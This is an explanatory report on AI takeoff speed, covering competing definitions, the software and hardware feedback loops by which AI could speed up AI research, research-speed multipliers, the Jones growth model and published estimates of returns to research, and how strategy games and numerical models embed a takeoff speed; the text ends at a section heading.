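# Takeoff Speed and Compounding AI Progress in Models and Strategic Games of AI Development

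## What does takeoff speed mean, and why must a simulation assume one?

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. Takeoff speed is the calendar time between two milestones in that period, so a figure for it means little unless the writer names both. Serious writers have considered takeoffs lasting anywhere from minutes to centuries. The range is this wide partly because they disagree about how AI progress works and partly because they use the same phrase for different intervals.

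The idea behind takeoff speed is older than the term. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good argued that a machine able to outdo any human at every intellectual activity would also outdo humans at designing machines. It could then design a machine better than itself, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the passage.

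### Four clocks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to a machine radically more intelligent than people. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets out his three cases: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom also identified intermediate points, including a "crossover" after which the system does most of the work of improving itself. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one. His ranges leave gaps, since a takeoff of two weeks fits none of them, and the endpoints are vaguer than they look. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, complained that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

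*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) avoids the vagueness by defining takeoff speed in terms of world economic output. Under this definition, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by recent standards, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with a recent rate of about 3%.

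Kokotajlo checked this definition against estimates of world output going far back into prehistory. He looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before in four times as many. He found two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other, based on very sparse records, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be the first event of its kind in about five thousand years. That makes it unusual, but a handful of reconstructed figures for the Neolithic is hardly enough to estimate how unusual.

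A third clock runs on work. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how many years would pass between the day AI could readily automate a fifth of all cognitive tasks and the day it could do the same for every one of them. Nearly every word of that needs a definition, and he supplies them in the full *Takeoff speeds report*. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that goes on in the brain, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts. The percentages weight each task by pay:

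weight of task T = (money people earned doing T in 2020) ÷ (all money people earned in 2020)

"Readily" means that firms would profit from rearranging their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" requires enough compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, to replace everyone doing the task, so one very capable system with hardware for only a single copy automates almost nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports Davidson's answer as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

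The remaining clock uses milestones inside AI research. It might start when AI can do all the programming at a leading AI company, then measure the time until full automation of AI research (the point at which AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers and engineers without them) and the time until AI is far better at research than any human team. These milestones are closely tied to the reason for expecting a takeoff at all, which is that AI might speed up the research that produces better AI. They are also hard to observe from outside. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, judges that the leading laboratories are best placed to track how far AI has automated their own research, and that outsiders working from indirect signals would do so far less reliably.

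Davidson sorts such measures into two kinds. Capabilities takeoff concerns what AI systems can do, and impact takeoff concerns how they have actually affected the world. Christiano's measure is of impact, and the other three are of capability. Davidson thinks impact is probably more important and harder to forecast, because it also depends on regulation, adoption and scarce equipment. In his own growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. Kokotajlo is more critical of the economic measure, arguing in *Why AI Takeover Might Happen Before GDP Accelerates* that world output is only loosely and noisily related to the things people want a takeoff forecast for.

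### One history on all four

Different measures of takeoff speed can give very different results, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive work at the start of 2030 and 100% at the start of 2042. AI research is fully automated slightly earlier, at the start of 2041, and a year later AI is far beyond any human research team. By the start of 2043, AI is radically superintelligent in general. Licensing rules and cautious employers keep AI out of most workplaces until 2042, so world output grows 3% a year until then. Output grows 20% in 2042, as those barriers fall, and doubles in 2043.

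| Clock | What it shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: 20% to 100% of cognitive work | 12 years | Slow, about four times his own estimate |
| Research milestones: full automation of AI research to far beyond human teams | 1 year | Quick, though no agreed label exists |
| Bostrom: human level to superintelligence | 1 year | Moderate |
| Christiano: is there a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling? | No; output grows about 31% in the four years before 2043 | Fast |

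The forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes the same point about a world in which AI hardly affects the economy until it is close to transforming it. The point is less general than it sounds, because the result depends on how fast AI output grows. A reply to the post assumes that AI and human work are perfect substitutes, so that total output is the sum of the two, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the economy then comes as AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the four years before that, AI output has risen from almost nothing to match human output, and human output has grown a bit as well, so the economy has already doubled and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, with no four-year doubling before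 it, so the takeoff counts as fast. Christiano's test therefore gives "fast" when AI's contribution to the economy more than roughly triples each year, whether because the technology improved suddenly or because a legal barrier fell.

Takeoff can also be fast in capability but slow in economic impact. Davidson describes a scenario in which the economic effects take many decades to arrive because regulation and safety concerns ease only gradually.

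### What speed is not

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean the date at which AI reaches some milestone, which is separate from the speed of progress afterwards. A person can expect human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence a week later. But the two are related. Davidson points out that, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a faster takeoff goes with a later arrival, because the weaker systems that come first do less to speed up research.

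Subtracting one forecast date from another can give a misleading takeoff speed. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of experts whose median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The respondents may have expected 69 years of slow adoption. But the same review finds that the framing of a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, and the difference between two medians need not equal the median gap that respondents expected.

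Smoothness is distinct from speed. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend, and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. The definition doesn't depend on how steep the trend is. Astral Codex Ten compares Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still dangerous to ski. The textbook of the French AI safety centre CeSIA also covers speed and continuity under separate headings.

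Takeoff speed is also distinct from concentration, meaning how far one project gets ahead of the rest. Older writing often used "fast" to cover both. Christiano's essay opens by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group, which he labels fast takeoff, with a continuous acceleration spread across many. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the intelligence explosion, treated whether such an explosion would be local or distributed as a separate topic. Speed and concentration are linked. Davidson expects a faster takeoff to leave less time for advances to spread, which would raise the chance that one actor gains enough of a lead to dominate everyone else. But three companies could stay level with each other through a six-month takeoff, and one government could keep a monopoly through a takeoff that lasts twenty years.

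### Models and games

People simulate AI development in two ways. The first is a numerical model, a set of equations that a computer steps forward in time. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* introduces one example, Davidson's model, as a public website where visitors can change the inputs and see how the forecast changes. In that framework, capability rises continuously with training compute and with work on better algorithms.

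The second is a game in which people play the governments and companies. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, divide such games by size. In decision games, participants spend an hour or two responding to a prompt and some questions, and their answers usually don't affect the story. Full-scale wargames run for days and can take a year to prepare. Tabletop exercises fall between the two, and their players act through a developing scenario. Most games about AI takeoff are tabletop exercises, and they share a few terms. The facilitator runs the game and decides what follows from the players' moves. A turn is one round of moves and represents a period of time in the story. A technology tree is a fixed chart of which advances must come before which others. In *Intelligence Rising*, the exercise that Gruetzemacher and colleagues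 ran, teams commit their moves in secret each turn, and every move includes choosing where on the tree to put research effort.

Any game with turns and a technology tree has a takeoff speed, even if the designer chose the numbers only to make the session finish on time. Suppose the tree has six levels between a human-level AI researcher and the top. The first level takes all the research a team can do in one turn, and each level the team reaches doubles its research capacity, because better AI helps with the work. If every level requires the same amount of research, the first takes one turn, the second half a turn and the third a quarter, so the team finishes all six in just under two turns. If each level requires twice as much research as the last, the team climbs one level per turn and finishes in six. If each requires three times as much, the climb takes about 21 turns. With one-year turns,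 the takeoff lasts about two years, six years or two decades. Cutting the turn to three months makes each takeoff four times faster.

In that example, the rules let the players' moves change the pace of progress. A designer can also fix progress in advance, announcing at each turn what AI can now do regardless of the players' moves. The game then needs no arithmetic to determine progress, but the dates of the announcements still set its speed. A free-form exercise with no tree also assumes a speed, because the facilitator must decide when the next system arrives. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who helped design the game they ran, acknowledge that they pushed its narratives in particular directions, sometimes unintentionally. In a numerical model, the modeler has an equivalent influence through the choice of constants.

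The assumed takeoff speed also determines how much players can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the events of the last century happening ten times faster while people think at their usual pace. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to reply to the Soviet ultimatum. Games create the same pressure by limiting the number of moves. *Intelligence Rising* allows each team two policy actions a turn, so a government has four actions in which to respond to the entire takeoff under the cheapest of the three price lists above, and about forty under the most expensive.

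## How can AI research speed up AI research?

In the last section's technology tree, each new level of AI simply doubles a team's research capacity. In the real world, better AI could raise research capacity by improving AI software, designing better chips or, with the help of robots, building more chips. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) treat these as separate feedback loops because their delays differ greatly, as do the people who control them. They admit that the number three is somewhat arbitrary, since each loop splits into faster and slower parts.

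### The software loop

Software here means nearly everything about an AI system except the hardware. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) include the network's structure, the training algorithm, the data, fine-tuning (further training for a particular role), prompting, and scaffolding (the code around a model that lets it, for example, use a web browser).

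In one cycle, AI systems might suggest a change, write the code for it and test it on small models. The changes that work would go into the next large training run, and the resulting model would be used for further research. If it needs half as much computing power to run as an earlier model of the same ability, the company can run twice as many copies on the same machines. If it is also more capable, each copy does better work. Eth and Davidson think efficiency has been doubling about every six months, roughly midway between estimates of eight months and about four months, which they consider cautious and generous respectively. They suspect that gains in ability have mattered even more, though these are harder to measure.

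Most of the delay comes from training a new leading model, which Davidson and colleagues estimate takes about three months. Changes made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, take much less time, and developers could try some of them within a day. Eth and Davidson suggest that the three months could shrink too, because better algorithms reduce the compute, and therefore the time, that a training run needs. It could, but a company can use each efficiency gain only once, so a doubling in efficiency would let it train either the same model in six weeks or a better one in three months.

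A single company can run the whole software loop on chips it already has. It can watch its own researchers and generate the data needed to automate their work. Partly for that reason, Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research before the work in either hardware loop.

### The two hardware loops

The chip technology loop improves the quality of chips through research and design at firms such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. If AI did this work, factories would produce more powerful chips, and AI companies would use them to train stronger models and run more copies. Some of those copies would then work on chip design.

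A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but a few better chips change little. Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as already exist would take about twelve months, based on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling about once a year. Half of all chips would then still be the old design, so if the new chips are twice as good, total computing power would be only one and a half times what it would have been with the old design. Advances in ASML's machines take longer to have an effect, because the new machines have to be built and installed before they can print any chips.

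In the chip production loop, robots would mine the materials for chip factories, build the factories and run them. The extra chips would run more AI, which would design better robots, which would build more factories. A new chip factory currently takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues think this delay could eventually become very short. They point to fruit flies, whose population can double in about a day, as evidence that something that computes can copy itself quickly. This is a weak argument for factories because, as they concede, a fly's brain can't run any program one chooses, and flexible computing power might take longer to make.

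These delays determine how often one gain can build on another. Suppose one round of any loop doubles research capacity. If a round takes three months, capacity grows sixteenfold in a year. If it takes three years, capacity grows by about 26% a year, and each round would have to multiply capacity by about 4,000 to keep up with the quarterly loop. So a designer who writes a single rule for how better AI speeds up research is choosing between very different processes.

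No AI company can run the hardware loops alone. Much of the expertise in chip research passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, so AI developers have little data to train on. The experiments are also physical. The chip supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Chip production also needs mining, construction and energy, so it depends on much of the wider economy. Davidson and colleagues expect countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, to play a larger part in chip production.

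AI can also speed up AI research by earning money, which requires neither robots nor AI that designs chips. Better models bring in revenue, which the company uses to buy more chips and data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider it clear that this is already happening at individual firms. They add that outside investment pays for most of the laboratories' spending, so for now the loop depends heavily on what investors expect.

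### How much faster does research go?

AI can do some of the work in these loops long before it can do all of it. The progress multiplier is the pace of AI research with AI help divided by the pace without it. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) ask how many weeks of progress without AI would equal one week with it. If the answer is five, the multiplier is five. They count only software progress and assume no large increase in compute in either case. If software and growing compute each supply half of AI progress, a software multiplier of five makes overall progress only three times as fast.

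The multiplier can be very different from the share of research work that AI does. If AI takes over 90% of the work at the old pace and the company lays off the people AI replaced, research goes no faster, so the multiplier is one.

Now suppose AI does that 90% ten times faster, while the other 10% takes as long as before. In a project that used to take 100 days, 90 days of work shrink to nine and the remaining ten days stay as they were. The project takes 19 days:

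multiplier = 1 ÷ (0.9/10 + 0.1) = 1 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 5.3

Even if the 90% took no time at all, the project would still take ten days, so the multiplier could never exceed ten. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The same sum for other shares and speeds gives:

| Share of work AI does | Multiplier if AI is 10 times faster | Multiplier if AI is 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
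| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | None |

Automating the last few tasks speeds up research the most. If AI works 100 times faster than people, automating half the work makes research about 2 times faster, automating nine-tenths makes it about 9 times faster, and automating all of it makes it 100 times faster. A laboratory could therefore truthfully report that AI does most of its research work even though its research goes only a few times faster. Output at a single task is an even poorer guide to the overall speedup. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but this does not mean that research went eight times faster.

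### Moving people to the remaining work

The 19-day calculation applies to one researcher who does every task in turn, and who now spends more than half the time on work AI cannot do, up from a tenth. But a laboratory might have 90 specialists who write code and ten who design experiments, with every result needing both kinds of work in fixed proportion. If AI makes the coders ten times faster and nobody changes jobs, the laboratory produces no more results than before, because the ten designers are no faster. To reach the 5.3-fold speedup, it has to move 43 coders into design, which leaves 47 coders and 53 designers.

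Moving people is therefore necessary just to reach the figure in the table. Whether a laboratory can do better depends on how far plenty of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds this into a model of a research team that divides a fixed budget among tasks. For AI that does 90% of the tasks at a tenth of the human cost, his equation reduces to:

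multiplier = [0.9 × (1/10)^s + 0.1]^(−1/s)

When s = 1, no amount of one task makes up for another, and the multiplier is 5.3 with a ceiling of 10, as before. When s = ½, tasks can moderately substitute for each other, and the multiplier is 6.8 with a ceiling of 100. The assumption about substitution therefore makes only a modest difference when AI has a tenfold advantage, but it matters a great deal when AI is vastly better than people at its share of the work.

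Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for coding relies on substitution of this kind. They guess that AI that makes coding about 100 times faster would make research as a whole about five times faster. The simple formula would give that result only if coding had taken up 81% of research time. They instead assume that plentiful code lets a laboratory catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop failing experiments early, run smaller ones, and give one team most of the machines for a while. These effects are plausible, but Kokotajlo and Lifland guess the size of each and multiply the guesses together. When they extended the method to AI that does a researcher's whole job, they got a multiplier of 417. They thought this was far too high and used 25 instead, and they acknowledge that the result also casts some doubt on their fivefold estimate for coding.

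Other tasks are harder to speed up. Adding people doesn't make an experiment finish sooner, and compute limits how many experiments can run at once. Choosing the right experiment may take a rare skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of theirs, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best people rather than its median ones. The median answer was 6.25 times. The sample is small, but if the answers are even roughly right, a coder moved into choosing experiments may add very little.

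The unautomated work can even get slower. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a post on the aleximas newsletter, gives the example of a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for reviews and attend meetings. Those steps may take longer if colleagues haven't adapted to handling AI's output, and the overall gain is then smaller than the simple formula predicts.

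### One-off speed-up and compounding

A high multiplier makes research fast, but doesn't necessarily make it keep getting faster. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes the initial speed-up when AI takes over research from any acceleration afterwards.

Two imaginary laboratories, Alder and Birch, each make one unit of progress a month. Alder buys a tool that triples its pace, which then stays constant, so it makes 36 units in the first year and 36 in the second. Birch's progress improves its own research tools, so its pace rises by 10% every month. It makes about 21 units in the first year and 67 in the second. Birch's monthly pace passes Alder's in month 13 and its total passes Alder's in month 21, so an observer who compared them at the end of the first year would probably have misjudged which would end up ahead.

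Birch's steady 10% is optimistic, because later improvements are usually harder to find. Birch's pace keeps rising only if better tools more than make up for harder problems. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the start of self-amplifying progress at the point where they do, rather than at any particular level of intelligence.

Partial automation also weakens compounding. If AI does 90% of the work, doubling its speed from 10 to 20 times human pace raises the overall speed multiplier from 5.3 to 6.9, a gain of 31%. The next doubling adds 18%, and the one after that 10%. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting pattern a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates on the parts of AI development that AI can help with, then stalls on the parts it can't. A spurt can also end because a technique reaches its limit. For example, a program that already uses a chip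 at 50% efficiency can at most double its performance.

To keep compounding, AI therefore has to take over more of the remaining tasks as well as improve at the ones it already does. The wider economy offers some precedent. In a preliminary study of American growth, Jones and Tonetti (2026) (Charles Jones, not the Jones of the research model above) estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. They attribute most of the benefit of automation to using these faster-improving machines for a growing share of tasks. On that account, automating a task brings continuing gains because the machine keeps improving.

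A takeoff can be fast without compounding. Eth and Davidson argue that, soon after AI research is fully automated, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which could immediately make progress much faster. If people working without AI would need twenty years to get from human-level automated researchers to systems far beyond them, a constant 20-fold speed-up would cut that to one year.

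## When does the feedback accelerate, and when does it fade?

Once AI does all the research, progress might stay at twenty times the human pace, keep accelerating or slow down. As with Birch, the outcome depends on the balance between better tools and harder problems. Charles Jones published an equation for that balance in 1995 to explain economic growth, and much of the work on AI takeoff borrows it.

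### The Jones model

Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant that only sets the units, the equation is:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, meaning how much AI capability a fixed amount of compute yields, and R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, measures the loss from working in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only 1.4 times as fast if λ is ½, because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the percentage rate at which the same team can improve it further.

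With a fixed team of humans, growth slows whenever β is above zero, so a field has to keep adding researchers just to hold its pace. This fits Eth and Davidson's observation that the number of researchers grew exponentially in the twentieth century while economic growth stayed roughly constant.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of A lets those chips do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

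growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows, although software still improves. Writers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, with the threshold at 1. Along a path of steady growth, r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 2, doubling cumulative research effort would make software four times as efficient.

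Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. In a toy example from Eth and Davidson, each doubling of efficiency requires one and a half times as much research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are working on it, so it takes three-quarters as long. If the research required exactly doubled each time, the pace would stay constant, and if it more than doubled, progress would slow.

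The same arithmetic applies to the technology tree at the start of this report. Prices that double at each level correspond to r = 1, and prices that triple correspond to r = 0.63. If every level has the same price, there are no diminishing returns and r is infinite, which is a far stronger assumption than a designer might realize.

### How long each doubling takes

With λ = 1, β is simply 1/r. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−1/r), and so:

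length of a doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes a month, the second takes about three weeks and the third about two. These times form a geometric series that sums to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or 3.4 months. At r = 1.2, the ratio is 0.89 and the sum is 9.2 months. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, and the total grows without limit.

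| r | Each doubling compared with the last | All doublings together | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.4 months | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 9.2 months | 4.0 months | 6.3 months |
| 1 | Equally long | No limit | 5 months | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | No limit | 10 months | 4.5 years |

Whether r is above or below the threshold makes a large difference only over ten doublings or more. The first five doublings, which make software 32 times as efficient, take four months at r = 1.2 and ten months at r = 0.7. If a 32-fold gain is enough to get from human-level researchers to systems far beyond them, takeoff should take less than a year in every row. For comparison with the bottom row, Eth and Davidson guess very roughly that the most capable systems now improve about 30-fold a year,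 with hardware and spending growing as well.

The table also assumes that working in parallel loses no efficiency (λ = 1). When λ is lower, the exponent in the formula becomes λ × (1/r − 1), which is closer to zero but has the same sign, so λ affects how sharply progress accelerates but not whether it does. At r = 2 with λ = ½, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and all of them together take 6.3 months instead of 3.4.

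### Why the infinite result cannot be literal

Taken literally, the first row of the table implies that software becomes infinitely efficient in the fourth month. The twentieth doubling would take about an hour and the thirtieth about two minutes, which leaves no time to train or test anything. The equation gives this result because it keeps β constant, which assumes that efficiency can always double again. But a fixed set of chips can perform only so many operations a second, which limits how much any program can do with them. As software approaches that limit, r has to fall towards zero.

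Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Eth and Davidson see no reason why it should lie just above the first AI systems that can do all AI research. They expect training those systems to take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests plenty of room for improvement. The comparison does suggest that much more efficient learning is physically possible, but it doesn't show whether researchers can find software that learns that way on AI chips, or whether r would stay above 1 while they looked.

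*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* assumes that the current way of building AI can only reach a certain level of capability. Its measure of difficulty grows without bound as capability nears that limit, so any acceleration eventually ends. A new way of building AI can raise the limit and start another burst of acceleration. The model also includes a delay between an improvement and its effect on later research, which limits how fast capability can grow. If each extra gain in capability produces two further gains of the same size after six months, the extra gains can at most double every six months, however much effort goes into research.

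A ceiling affects how far a takeoff goes much more than how soon it happens. At r = 2, a ceiling 1,000 times the starting level stops progress after 3.3 months, when a takeoff without a ceiling would have had only three or four days left to run.

Exactly exponential growth seems unlikely to arise by chance, since it requires r to be exactly 1. Eth and Davidson suggest that people could still keep progress close to exponential by tightening rules when AI seems to be moving too fast and relaxing them when it seems slow, much as governments imposed and lifted restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Players in a game could therefore produce steady exponential growth even if the underlying rules would otherwise make progress accelerate or fade.

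### Estimating r from history

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything. In the Jones equation, growth can stay constant only if the push from extra researchers cancels the drag from harder ideas, which means that λ × (growth of R) = β × (growth of A). Rearranged:

r = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that r is 1 for AI today, because software efficiency and research effort are both roughly tripling every year.

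Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI published more careful statistical estimates in 2024. For computer vision, they used the number of researchers as a proxy for effort and measured progress by the fall in the compute needed to train an image-recognition system. Eth and Davidson report the results for vision and four other fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several later estimates, including one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden and two by Ho and Parker Whitfill. Tadepalli also adds a new estimate based on the cost of running AI.

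| What improved | Estimate by | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Besiroglu and co-authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Computer chess | Besiroglu and co-authors | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Data needed to learn by trial and error | Besiroglu and co-authors | 1.6 | |
| Linear programming (an optimisation method) | Besiroglu and co-authors | 1.1 | |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | Besiroglu and co-authors | 3.5 | |
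| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Mainly the compute needed to run AI | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.5 |

Most of the central values are above 1, which is some evidence for acceleration. But most of the ranges include 1, and the field with the highest value, logic puzzles, has little to do with training language models.

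Eth and Davidson also estimated r for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while employment and degrees in computing grew by around 7% a year, giving an r of about 4. They advise being especially cautious about this estimate. Another reason for caution is that close to half of the classes they considered had barely improved, and the median class ranks just above that group. A slightly different list of algorithms could have given an r near zero.

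Their overall estimate of r for AI software is between 1 and 4. They reach it by adjusting the statistical results upwards, perhaps doubling them because better training combines with better fine-tuning and scaffolding, and perhaps doubling them again because AI has gained new abilities as well as efficiency. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more and more compute for experiments, and a software intelligence explosion would not provide that growth. Each adjustment is reasonable but is still a guess, and together they move r by more than the gap between the original estimates and the threshold.

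Hardware has scored higher on the same measure. Davidson estimates about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022, though Eth and Davidson think these figures may be somewhat high. The months or years it takes to turn each idea into chips are therefore more likely to hold back the chip technology loop than a shortage of good ideas is.

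### Poor measurements on both sides of the fraction

Research effort is hard to measure. A count of papers about language processing leaves out work that language models borrowed from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, relies on a kind of shortcut between layers that first proved useful in computer vision. Counting staff at AI companies leaves out universities, where research has probably grown more slowly. Including them would therefore lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. A headcount also gives all researchers equal weight, although the average newcomer to a booming field may be better or worse than those already in it.

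Progress is harder still to measure. Many of the estimates use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each one needs once trained. Tadepalli therefore focuses mainly on the falling price of achieving a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. After he removes hardware improvements, this measure gives efficiency growth of 1.17 a year, continuously compounded, which is a little more than a threefold increase each year. This estimate is based on a few freely downloadable models over about a year and a half, so he combines it with three estimates based on training. The lowest of those three, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, counts only improvements that help at any scale of compute and gives growth of 0.09 a year.

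Research labour at AI companies has been growing at about 0.86 a year in the same terms. Dividing the highest efficiency figure by that gives r = 1.4, and dividing the lowest gives r = 0.1. The choice between published measures of progress can therefore take a model from clear acceleration to almost immediate stagnation, even if its structure stays the same. The periods also don't match, because Tadepalli measures the growth of research labour mostly from late 2022, while the price data begin in April 2024.

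Even perfect data on steady growth would reveal only the ratio of λ to β. A field with little duplicated research, where ideas get harder quickly, can look the same as one with a lot of duplication, where ideas get harder slowly. Both would have the same r, but their doubling times would shorten at different rates after automation.

The equation may also not apply during a takeoff. Economists devised it for economies that grow by a few percent a year, whereas a takeoff might multiply research effort a thousandfold within a year or two. For any λ above zero, the equation implies that enough researchers could make a decade's progress in five minutes. But experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

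Experiments inside AI companies could replace some of this inference. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing what they produce. Since this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the people, twice the compute, or both. They also want companies to measure the same algorithmic improvements at several scales to see which ones work only with large amounts of compute. A survey is a weak substitute for a trial, but managers would be estimating directly how labour and compute affect progress, which researchers now infer from two trends that rose together.

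### When humans still do part of the work

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI does everything and that doubling the number of AI researchers is as good as doubling their productivity. Tadepalli objects that the second assumption implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, which determines how much work AI can do on the tasks it has mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

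The tasks that still need humans limit what efficiency can achieve on its own. For AI that does 90% of tasks, Tadepalli's central assumption about substitution raises that limit from tenfold to about 370-fold, and the limit rises further as AI learns more tasks. Capability on its own fails because the same chips have to cover more tasks, so learning a new one adds no labour.

Each condition has its own version of r. For efficiency, it is the 1.07 in the table. For capability, it is the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research doubles, which Tadepalli estimates at 3.45, with a range from 0.6 to 8.2. He starts with the length of task that AI can complete half the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR, and attributes slightly under half of its growth to software. He then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each time the length AI can complete doubles,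 about 60% of the remaining human work disappears. This last step is fragile because METR chose those tasks to test AI systems, and a real laboratory may spend far more of its time on projects that last months.

Tadepalli then varied all the uncertain inputs together, and both conditions held in 49% of the trials. He warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The comparison between the two conditions is more robust, with efficiency the weaker one in 80% of trials. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of trials with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. However, his model never reaches full automation and leaves out the compute that experiments use.

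Cunningham and colleagues handle partial automation more simply, by multiplying r by the strength of two further links:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1

Each response is the percentage rise in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. If AI does all the research and its output is proportional to A, the two responses multiply to 1 and the condition is again r > 1. While people still do much of the work, the first response is weak, and progress can fade even with r well above 1. Using r = 1, the authors calculate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, would have to raise research productivity by 15% for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They estimate the actual rise at 9%, based on Anthropic engineers' reports of a fourfold speed-up, a figure the authors think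 is too high. They conclude that the loop is probably still below the threshold, but that the response has been getting stronger.

### Several loops at once

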